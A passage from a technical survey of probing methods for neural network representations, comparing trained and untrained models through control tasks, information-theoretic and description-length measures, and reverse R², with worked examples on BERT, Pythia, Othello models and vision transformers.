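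On the random GPT-2, the probe scored only 3.1 points higher on real tags than on random ones, as one would expect if random word vectors carry no grammatical information and the probe has to memorise either set of labels. Even this gap may overstate the difference, since the most frequent label covered 12.6% of the real items but only 6.6% of the control items. Hewitt and Liang draw control labels from the real distribution to avoid such a mismatch.

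Training could raise selectivity by making the real task easier or by making words harder to recognise. To distinguish these effects, a comparison of trained and untrained networks needs the real-task and control-task accuracies of both.

### Should a probe lose credit for memorising?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the design of control tasks. The tasks remove ambiguity by giving each word a single label, so "love" is either always a noun or always a verb. The best possible solution is a look-up table with a default guess for new words, which has no learned parameters and looks nothing like language. They also ask why memorisation should count against a probe when learning a language involves memorising thousands of words.

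Pimentel and colleagues think a researcher should use the most accurate probe available. Hewitt and Liang had defended selective probes partly by looking at the errors of a probe with a hidden layer, which often mislabelled singular names. For example, it tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, apparently because it had combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that such mistakes are a reason to use a better probe, because a less accurate one misreads the network more often overall.

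Their argument is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing a vector reduces uncertainty about a label when any function can be used to predict the label from the vector. By this measure, learning the task and extracting the information are the same thing. They also prove that if every word in every sentence gets a unique vector, the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences do.

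This last result makes mutual information useless for comparing trained and untrained networks. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that transformers with random weights also give different prompts different vectors, so a trained network and a random one would tie by definition, however much a linear probe's results on them differed. The theory that next-token training makes concepts linear is about how easily one can read a property, and Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a reasonable goal, though their measure doesn't capture it.

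Knowing that "keys" is a noun is knowledge of language even when it is memorised, but if a probe learns it from its own labelled examples, the knowledge is in the probe's weights. The probe could have learned the opposite label from the same network just as easily. Low selectivity is therefore a sign that next-token training may have had nothing to do with the probe's success, whether or not memorising counts as a fault.

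### Control functions

Instead of changing the labels, Pimentel and colleagues change the vectors. A control function c takes the network's vector R for a word and strips out some of its information, for instance everything except the word's identity. For a property T, they define the gain as

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where I is mutual information. The gain is the amount that the context adds to what the word alone reveals. They estimated it for multilingual BERT in 11 languages with two kinds of context-free word vectors. One kind came from fastText, a system that learns word vectors from large amounts of text. The other started out random and learned only from the probing labels, which makes it close to a pure memoriser.

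In English, the part-of-speech tag of a word has an entropy of 3.61 bits. Probes reduced this to 0.64 bits with the memorising vectors, 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better than the memorising vectors in all 11 languages but better than fastText in only five. On grammatical relations, BERT did better than fastText in every language, by at most 12% of the total entropy.

The estimates can also be negative, as they were for Turkish tags, although the true gain cannot be. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting probes on limited data. In practice, then, their measure still depends on how easily a probe can extract the information.

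FastText vectors are also trained on text, so training could have a large effect on the word vectors even if the gain over fastText is small.

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz argued that the dispute matters less than it seems. They concluded from theory and experiments that controlling the labels and controlling the vectors are equivalent if the control is random. This result applies to choosing a probe for estimating mutual information. A control task still cannot replace an untrained network, as the near-tie between ELMo and the untrained LSTM shows.

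### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that probe accuracy often fails to distinguish pretrained networks from random ones, or real labels from random ones. Researchers had responded by shrinking the probe or its training set until a difference appeared. Voita and Titov instead use a single measure of both how well a probe does and how much effort it needs.

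Imagine that two people both have the network's vectors, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other. A good probe shortens the message. If it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.07 bits at p = 0.95. The receiver also needs the probe, and there are two ways to account for this:

- The variational code charges for the probe's weights. It treats each weight as uncertain and charges less for weights that need little precision, so a simple rule costs fewer bits than a complicated one.
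- The online code sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any probe. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, so a probe that learns from few examples saves bits early.

In this example of the online code, a property has two classes and there are 1,000 labels. Probes on a trained and an untrained network end up equally good, but the probe on the untrained network takes longer to get there:

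| Block | Trained: p of correct label | Trained: bits | Untrained: p of correct label | Untrained: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Labels 101–200 | 0.8 | 32 | 0.55 | 86 |
| Labels 201–400 | 0.9 | 30 | 0.7 | 103 |
| Labels 401–1,000 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.95 | 44 |
| Total | | 207 | | 334 |

Final accuracy would be the same for the trained and untrained networks, but the code for the untrained network is 61% longer. Zhang and Bowman found a difference between trained and untrained networks by cutting the labelled data to 1%. The online code covers the whole range of training-set sizes at once.

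For ELMo, Voita and Titov compared real tagging with Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a probe with two hidden layers. The lengths are in kilobits, for about 950,000 labels:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
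| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random labels are fairly close (97.5% and 91.9%), but the random labels take more than five times as many bits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, yet the real ones still have the shorter code because words with the same tag have something in common that a simpler rule can use. The two coding methods agree closely, and Voita and Titov found that code lengths were stable across ten probe sizes and designs, whereas accuracies were not.

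Comparing code lengths for trained and untrained networks requires the same care in choosing which weights to randomise and how to scale the vectors. The probe used to compute the code lengths should be linear if the aim is to test for linear structure in particular.

### Measuring what a layer adds to the words

Subtracting one probe's score from another's can hide information when the two sets of vectors encode different things. Suppose that 90% of the words in a text have only one possible tag and the other 10% have two, equally common. A probe on word embeddings gets 95% right. A probe on a layer that encodes only the tags of the ambiguous words gets those 10% right and guesses the rest, for a total of perhaps 37%. The layer scores 58 points lower than the embeddings, even though it encodes the information they lack.

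Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both. If B is the baseline vector and R is the layer's vector, they compute

score of a probe on [B; R] − score of a probe on [B; 0],

where the brackets mean joining two vectors end to end and 0 is a vector of zeros. In the example, the first probe scores 100% and the second 95%, so the layer adds 5 points.

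With a suitable score, this difference estimates conditional V-information. Like mutual information, V-information measures a reduction in uncertainty, but it counts only what functions from a chosen family V can extract. If V contains only linear classifiers, a random map and a trained one can differ in V-information even when neither loses any information. Choosing V therefore means choosing a hypothesis about the form in which the network represents the property. For the log-odds theory, that form is linear.

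Applying this to ELMo helped with a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open. Its first layer gave better tagging accuracy and its second gave higher selectivity, so which one represents parts of speech better? The values are bits of V-information beyond the word embeddings, for linear probes:

| Property | Simple difference, layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
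| Part of speech, finer English tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

The first layer stays ahead, but half or more of its lead on parts of speech disappears. The second layer had mainly lost information that the word embeddings already supplied. Hewitt and colleagues found the same in RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, where information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers but the portion not in the embeddings persisted much deeper. For names and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend.

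To study training, a researcher could take B from a layer of the untrained network, instead of from word embeddings, and R from the same layer of the trained network. The result would estimate what a linear probe can extract after training that it could not extract from the random layers. The joint probe has twice as many useful coordinates as a probe on B alone, so replacing R with vectors from a second untrained network would show how much of the gain comes from width.

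Conditional V-information is defined by the best function in the family, so unlike description length, it does not account for how many examples the probe needs. The two methods can be combined by measuring how many bits the code saves when the probe gets R as well as B.

### Controls for properties that do not belong to words

Researchers now probe many properties of sentences, stories or steps in a chain of reasoning. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit word-level properties and that it is less clear how to extend them to other kinds. The general principle is to identify what a probe could use as a shortcut and assign the random labels based on it.

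Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, provide a good example. They let two language models reason step by step on 25 tasks and saved the internal vector at every token. They then copied each vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the vector by whether that run gave the right answer. A linear probe had to predict this label. The obvious shortcut is position, because vectors from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones. They built two controls around it:

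- The origin control gives all vectors at the same position in the chain one random label. A probe can learn these labels only by working out the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but everything else about the labels becomes random.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful vector gets a higher score than an unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

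| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Using only each position's success rate, a probe can reach only about 0.55, so position explains little of the real score. The within-position control tests for this shortcut more directly because it preserves the pattern a probe might exploit. The origin control shows that the vectors reveal position to some extent, but its labels are arbitrary.

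Random labels are a much less informative control when they are not tied to anything that recurs. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted which of four answers the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would eventually choose. Their attention probe, which takes a learned weighted average over many positions, was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 31.9% for a linear probe on single positions. When trained on random labels, the attention probe scored 28.2%, which is close to chance. They conclude that the probe reads the answer from the model rather than computing it separately.

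The random-label result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If every question gets its own random label and the test questions are new, no probe can beat guessing, however much it can memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, memorising helps because the same words appear in the test data with the same labels. A control with independent labels can reveal a leak between the training and test sets, but it can't rule out that a powerful probe solved the original questions by itself, because such a probe would also score at chance on the control.

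Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, also found near-chance accuracy with shuffled labels, for properties such as whether a character in a story acted intentionally. Their other checks were more demanding. For one set of stories, they tested each probe on a type of scenario missing from its training data. They also compared the probes with classifiers that saw only weighted word counts. The probes outperformed these classifiers at most layers in three of the five models, but not in the two smallest, which had about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

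### When the test words are all new

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that their experiment needs no control task. They trained linear probes to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple". No test word appeared in the training set, so memorising the count for each training word would not help a probe on the test set.

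If none of the test words occur in the training data, the first term of the ceiling formula is zero, and the ceiling on control accuracy is the rate of guessing. Every probe would then have the same control accuracy, and selectivity would just be real accuracy minus a constant.

Even when the test words are new, they can share tokens with the training words. A language model may split "distribution" and "solution" so that both end in the same token, and a probe could memorise how many i's that token contains. Datta and colleagues reply that each new word is a new combination of tokens. This prevents the probe from looking up the whole answer, but it could still look up part of it. Their strictest test avoids this problem because the probe predicts the count within a single token, and no token appears in both the training and test sets.

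In that test, the split also partly replaces the comparison with an untrained network. Independent random vectors contain no information about the spelling of a new token, so a linear probe on a fully random network should do no better than guessing, and any accuracy reliably above chance must come from training. This does not hold for properties that depend on how familiar words combine.

### Which part of training made the probe selective?

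High selectivity on a trained network shows that real labels are easier for the probe to predict than random ones, but not which part of training made them easier, or even that the layer under study learned anything. Someone who saw only the first ELMo layer's selectivity could easily credit that layer with an advantage that Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM mostly had too.

The rise in selectivity that Li and colleagues found in GPT-2 reflects everything that pretraining changed, so comparison with a fully random network does not show which change caused it either. A model trained on the same text to fill in missing words, or one trained with a different output layer, might show a similar rise.

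## Trained against untrained language models: four worked comparisons

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its test against 100 random networks to three properties: sentiment, parts of speech and geographical location. The fourth comparison comes from research on the board game Othello. Its baseline is simpler, but it shows how much the gap between trained and untrained networks can depend on the choice of labels.

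### Sentiment in BERT

The property is whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The network is BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates per vector. For each of 1,000 sentences, the experiment averages the vectors at a layer and gives the average to a linear probe. In each of ten rounds, the probe trains on 900 sentences and predicts the labels of the other 100, so that each sentence is tested once. The null networks are 100 copies of BERT with all their weights redrawn at random.

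Probes on the trained BERT were better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. The trained model's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers.

Averaging probably helps the random networks here. At the embedding layer, ignoring position, the average vector is the sum of each word's random vector multiplied by its share of the sentence. A linear probe on this average is a word-count classifier restricted to 768 random coordinates. It can learn that "wonderful" counts towards a positive label and "awful" towards a negative one, which is enough to classify many film reviews. A sentence such as "not bad at all" requires more than word counts, but ordinary reviews may contain few of these.

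The experiment also had limited power to detect a real advantage. Each probe had only 900 training sentences for 768 coordinates. Without a strong penalty on its weights, the probe would overfit on almost any network, which makes good vectors harder to tell from bad ones.

So training added nothing measurable to a linear readout of averaged vectors on these sentences. This is weak evidence about sentiment in general. For example, Reblitz-Richardson's probes for positive and negative adjectives improved over the first few thousand training steps of OLMo-2. The result on averaged vectors is also no evidence against the log-odds explanation. BERT learned to fill in missing words through a softmax much like the one in a next-token model, but the average over a sentence never enters that softmax, so the explanation implies nothing about that average.

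### Parts of speech and word forms

The second experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used the same network and the same kind of null, but tested a property of single words. At each layer, a logistic regression predicted the part-of-speech tag of every token in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, the only layers where the trained BERT did significantly better than the random copies. The effects were also much smaller than those measured against always guessing the most frequent tag.

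According to the paper, we should not conclude that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already available from the tokens and survives passing through random layers. Probes on the random copies can also benefit from memorising each word's usual tag, because many words appear in both the training and test sentences.

In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) removed most of this advantage. They built 247 tasks in 42 languages, each about one grammatical feature of one part of speech, such as the tense of English verbs or the case of Hungarian nouns. In "I read your letter yesterday", for example, the probe has to label "read" as past tense. Each task has 2,000 training and 200 test sentences, and no target word appears in both sets.

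Their probe had a small hidden layer and took a weighted sum of all the layers, with weights it learned itself. Linear probes came within 0.25 percentage points of it. These are average accuracies over all tasks for multilingual BERT and for XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text:

| What the probe reads | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most frequent label) | 41.0 | 41.0 |
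| Fully random network | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Trained embeddings alone | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Fully trained network | 90.4 | 91.8 |

Training raised the probe's accuracy on multilingual BERT by 23.4 points. The trained layers add 16.9 points over a baseline of random layers on trained embeddings, but only 10.4 points over the trained embeddings alone. Adding random layers to the trained embeddings lowered accuracy, even though the probe could have learned to ignore them, so a baseline with random layers can exaggerate what the trained layers contribute.

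A fully random network reaches 67% on words that the probe has never seen, probably because these words share endings with words the probe was trained on. Multilingual BERT splits the target words into 3.1 pieces on average, and in nearly all tasks the probe read the vector of the last piece, so it could memorise common endings such as "-ed".

Acs and colleagues then hid the two words on either side of the target, or shuffled the whole sentence. The accuracy of probes on random networks changed by less than one point, so these probes barely used the context. The trained models were much more sensitive to these changes. Much of what training added was therefore information from the surrounding words in a form that the probe could use.

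For this reason, Acs and colleagues chose a small LSTM over random networks as their main baseline. The LSTM reads the sentence letter by letter and learns only from the 2,000 labelled examples. It reached 85.0%, 5.4 points below multilingual BERT. This makes it a more demanding standard for judging whether a pretrained model is worth having. But the LSTM learns the task itself, so the 5.4 points do not measure how much pretraining changed BERT's vectors. The random network is still the right starting point for measuring that.

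Trained and untrained networks can also differ in how many dimensions a probe needs to predict a property. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) projected BERT's vectors onto d dimensions, trained a probe with a hidden layer on the result, and found the smallest d that kept accuracy within 0.05 of the best value. At BERT's first layer, predicting parts of speech required 5 dimensions in the trained network and 14 in an untrained one. Predicting random labels for the same words required 128 dimensions in the trained network.

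We would expect this if the untrained network mainly identifies individual words. Training seems to move words with the same tag closer together, so fewer dimensions are enough to tell the tags apart. But the probe after the projection was non-linear, so the result shows how compact the information is and does not establish a single linear direction.

The difference in accuracy was largest for grammatical structure. One task was to find the word on which a given word depends:

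| BERT layer | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Untrained | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The trained layers make this relation easier to find up to layer 8, while random layers steadily obscure it. But some of the gap may arise because the probes on the untrained BERT didn't train well. A random network should make individual words easy to recognise, yet in Hewitt and Liang's control version of this task, these probes were right only about a third of the time. Probes on the trained BERT scored between 0.65 and 0.80.

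These experiments disagree less than their main results suggest. The gap between trained and untrained networks is small when most of the test words are familiar, as in the 500 sentences, because memorising those words works nearly as well as having a trained network. The gap exceeds 20 points when the target words are new. Ray Choudhury and Kalra saw the gap widen in the same way within a single experiment when they removed repeated items from their test sets. Training seems to matter less for tagging familiar words than for applying what the probe has learned to other words.

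### Place coordinates in Pythia-160m

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) made one of the best-known claims based on linear probes, that language models learn linear representations of space and not just a collection of superficial statistics. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Meta's Llama-2 models and used ridge regressions to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the vector of the last token. On held-out places, R² was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. Probes with a hidden layer did only slightly better, at 0.90 and 0.93.

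*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the experiment on Pythia-160m, a much smaller model, with vectors averaged over the tokens of a name. This time the 100 null networks had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, much as they lowered the scores for multilingual BERT. Probes on the trained layers scored slightly higher than probes on the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores.

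The advantage of 25 standard deviations measures how certain the difference is, not how large. Random layers on the same embeddings produce scores very similar to one another. If their standard deviation were 0.002, for example, 25 standard deviations would be an R² difference of 0.05. The trained layers were also compared with a score of 0.38, which is easier to beat than the 0.45 available before any layer had processed the names.

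All the networks share trained embeddings, so the experiment isolates what the trained layers added. Measuring the total effect of training would require a fully random Pythia. Without one, the 0.45 could come from geography that the embeddings learned, or from a probe that memorised where places with certain tokens in their names tend to be.

The second possibility is more serious than it may seem. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates without any language model, using only counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. Here are the results next to the original probe scores for Llama-2, all as R²:

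| Places | Spelling alone | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Spelling alone predicts world coordinates better than Pythia's embeddings do. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Garg picked the best of several linear and non-linear methods and used far more features than Pythia's embeddings have dimensions. Still, an R² of 0.45 does not prove that a network has learned geography. Spelling helps predict location because some names include a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and many others follow the spelling habits of one language.

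The original claim passes this check for places worldwide. Spelling leaves 39% of the variance unexplained, and the Llama-2 probes explain 70 to 77% of that remainder. The same is broadly true for the United States. For New York City, the smaller model's probe does worse than spelling and the larger model's does about equally well, so these scores are not evidence that either model has a map of the city.

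The layers of Pythia-160m added little, but this may not be true of Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark found that larger models did better in both families, and that Llama-2 did much better than Pythia. They suspected that this was because Llama-2 was trained on more text, about 2 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion. In Llama-2, accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers, which suggests that its layers contribute more than those of Pythia-160m. Randomising the layers of Llama-2 would test this directly.

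A high R² does not establish which features training made linear. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might have a separate direction for each country and no direction for latitude. Suppose the directions for Norway, France and Kenya are perpendicular, and these countries lie at average latitudes of about 64, 47 and 0 degrees. A probe could use these three numbers as its weights and place every town at its country's average latitude. R² would be high because latitude varies much more between these countries than within them, but the latitudes would come from the probe rather than the model.

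They tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. Their error measure is the share of places whose predicted position is closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model itself has learned some geography, but accept that a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

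This matters more than the exact R² for the theory that next-token training makes concepts linear, because the log-odds explanation applies to binary concepts. "In France" is binary and latitude is not, so a set of country directions would fit the theory at least as well as a linear map of the world.

### Board state in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move changes the colour of any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves such as "C4" and "D3", with no information about the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for the untrained network.

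The property is the state of each square: black, white or empty. Li and colleagues fitted linear probes and probes with a hidden layer to three networks: the one trained on random games, one trained on about 140,000 championship games (a fifth of them held back for validation), and a network with random weights. The table gives error rates at the best layer for each network:

| Probe | Random weights | Championship games | Random games |
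|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%, so even the random network appears to contain information about the board. Information about which squares are occupied accounts for this. A linear function of the moves can determine whether a square has a disc, because a disc changes colour but never leaves the board. A probe that identified the occupied squares perfectly but assigned their colours at random would be wrong on half of them, an error of 23.5%. All three linear probes have errors close to that, so their results are little evidence of whether the networks represent the colours.

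Training seems to add about 6 points when measured with a linear probe. It adds almost 24 when the probe has a hidden layer, which barely improves the random network's result. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network and board positions but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, the linear probe's accuracy at the best layer rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

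The two sets of labels are related in this way:

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | theirs | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | theirs | black |

Suppose the network has one coordinate for "mine or theirs" and another for whose turn it is. The colour depends on the combination of the two, so a linear probe for colour on these coordinates fails, as in the agreement example. A linear probe for "mine or theirs" fails in the same way if the network stores colour and turn instead. If the probe were fitted only to positions with Black to move, "mine" would always mean "black", and the two labellings would be identical.

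The terms "mine" and "theirs" suit a next-move predictor because they make the rules for a legal move the same for both players. The network can therefore use one set of computations on every turn, instead of the two it would need with colours.

It is harder to say how large the gap to an untrained network is under the new labels. Nanda and colleagues report that linear probes on a random network reach 34 to 37% accuracy. That is too low to be a fair baseline, because always answering "empty" does better, and Li and colleagues obtained 71 to 73% from linear probes on their random network. Using the lower figure would inflate the effect of training to more than 60 percentage points.

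Garg provides a more useful reference point by measuring how well one can predict the board without working out any captures. Knowing who placed each disc, and when, was enough for 80% accuracy on colours and 81% on "mine" and "theirs". In the same experiment, linear probes on the trained network scored 74% on colours and 99% on "mine" and "theirs", and only the second score requires knowledge of captures.

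The two labellings are about equally hard to predict from the moves, so a random network would probably do about equally well on both. Its error on "mine" and "theirs" would then also be near 27%, and training would add about 26 points to the linear probe's accuracy instead of 6. Fitting probes for the new labels to several random networks would test this estimate.

Two findings suggest that Nanda and colleagues did not just search for labels that happened to work. First, adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the network's vectors changed its predictions to match the altered board, reducing the average number of wrong moves from 2.72 to 0.10. Second, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, which makes it less likely that a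 probe simply learned the answer from its labels.

In general, though, choosing labels is like choosing a layer. A linear probe may score low because the researcher's labels don match how the network represents the property, so a small gap between trained and untrained networks does not show that training left the property non-linear. A researcher who tries ten labellings on a trained network and reports the best score should try the same ten on every random network and compare that score with the best from each.

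## Measures that separate learned linear structure from a rich random map

If a probe on an untrained network already scores close to 1, training can barely raise the score, however much it changes the vectors. With enough random features, a probe can score this high on any sufficiently smooth property.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measures that can differ between networks with the same probe accuracy: reverse R², spectral concentration and transfer to new conditions.

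### Predicting the vectors from the property

An ordinary probe predicts a property z from a vector h. Reverse R² comes from the opposite regression, which predicts every coordinate of h from z:

reverse R² = 1 − (squared error of the predicted vectors) / (total variance of the vectors).

We can write the vectors as h = Az + μ + ε, where μ is a constant, Az is the part that is linear in the properties, and ε is uncorrelated with them. Then

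reverse R² = variance of Az / (variance of Az + variance of ε).

For example, let z be 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. Network A represents subjects as (z, 3) or (z, −3), and network B represents them as (3z, 1) or (3z, −1). Each network's vectors are equally common. A probe can recover z perfectly from the first coordinate in both networks. In network A, that coordinate has a variance of 1 and the unrelated second coordinate has a variance of 9, so reverse R² is 1/10. In network B, the variances are swapped, so reverse R² is 9/10.

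| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse R² | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ceiling on reverse R² | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Spectral concentration | 0 | 1 |

The ceiling is there because a few properties cannot account for all the variance of vectors that vary in hundreds of directions. It depends on the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. If their variances are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ..., then for r linearly independent properties

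reverse R² ≤ (λ₁ + ... + λᵣ) / (sum of all λ).

Network B reaches its ceiling and network A reaches a ninth of it.

Spectral concentration measures whether the leading components are linear functions of the properties. The researcher keeps only the first r components, rescales each to a variance of 1, and computes reverse R² again. In network A, the leading component is the unrelated coordinate, so reverse R² is 0.

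For the transfer test, the researcher subtracts each condition's mean vector, fits an ordinary probe under one condition, and scores it under another. This test does not depend on how much variance the property accounts for.

### A simulation with known answers

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the measures on a small artificial network. They drew two variables at random from a square, turned them into 256 fixed random cosines, and passed these through two layers. In one version the weights of the layers stayed random. In the others, they trained the layers together with a linear readout to report the two variables, either with or without weight decay, which penalises large weights. These are the results for a width of 1,024:

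| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Variance in the two leading components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 | 25% |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.6% |

The two trained networks solved the task equally well, but only the one trained with weight decay had a reverse R² close to 1. The likely reason is that reading a variable from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights. Penalising those weights favours networks in which the variables lie along the highest-variance directions.

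Reporting reverse R² only as a fraction of its ceiling can mislead. The random network's two leading components hold only a quarter of its variance, so a reverse R² of 0.2 is about four-fifths of its ceiling. That fraction makes the random network look much closer to the trained networks than it is.

The other two measures became less useful as the networks got wider. Spectral concentration in the random network rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024. In the transfer test, probes trained on points near the centre of the square had to predict points further out. At large widths, probes on the random network did nearly as well as those on the trained network. Both measures could have the same problem in language models, which have thousands of coordinates, although text depends on far more than two variables.

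### Pretrained vision models

The main experiments used SVG-World, the drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Every layout exists in an underwater style and an American West style. For the 12 position coordinates, the pretrained vision transformer DINOv3-B/16 had a forward R² of 0.88 but a reverse R² of 0.18. With random weights, reverse R² was 0.02. In the underwater style, the pretrained network reached 35% of its ceiling and the random one reached 5%.

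Training therefore greatly increased the share of the vectors' variance that is linearly related to position, but most of the variance still is not. The reverse comparison is also more robust than the forward one, since changing the ridge penalty doubled the untrained network's forward R² but moved reverse R² by at most 0.004. This is probably because the reverse regression has only a few inputs and thousands of examples.

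For the transfer test, Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other, using vectors averaged over the image. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true positions:

| DINOv3-B/16 | Same style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Random weights | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The gap between the pretrained and random networks hardly changed between the two columns. It grew for the animals, because the pretrained network still reached about 0.76 in the other style while the random one fell to around zero. Kutluozen and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that pretraining creates directions for position. But even for the pretrained network, a correlation of 0.65 accounts for at most 42% of the variance in position, so the two styles only partly share these directions.

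They repeated the tests on other networks, with cross-validated penalties and, for the networks below, a single summary vector per image. Each cell gives the pretrained network first and the untrained one second:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
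| DINOv3-L/16 (larger) | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| CLIP-B/16 (trained on images and captions) | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The pretrained version of every network, including all six transformers tested, scored better than the untrained version on reverse R² and spectral concentration. In the transfer test, however, the untrained CLIP did almost as well as the pretrained one in the new style, and the untrained ResNet-50 did better than its pretrained version. A probe's direction can therefore transfer to new conditions for reasons unrelated to training, so a transfer test needs an untrained baseline as much as an ordinary probe does.

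Forward and reverse R² can also move in opposite directions. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Larger models may represent more things besides position, so position would make up a smaller share of what they represent.

For 20,000 photographs of celebrities, the properties were 40 yes-or-no attributes of each image, which are closer to the binary concepts in the log-odds explanation. Reverse R² for DINOv3-B/16 was 0.17 after pretraining (28% of its ceiling) and 0.07 with random weights (7% of its ceiling).

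### Where the untrained network scores higher

On three standard sets of artificial images, reverse R² pointed the other way. A probe could read the properties from the pretrained DINOv3-B/16 at least as well as from the untrained one, but they accounted for much more of the untrained network's variance:

| Images | Reverse R², pretrained / untrained | Share of ceiling | Effective number of dimensions |
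|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 | 4.4 / 1.9 |
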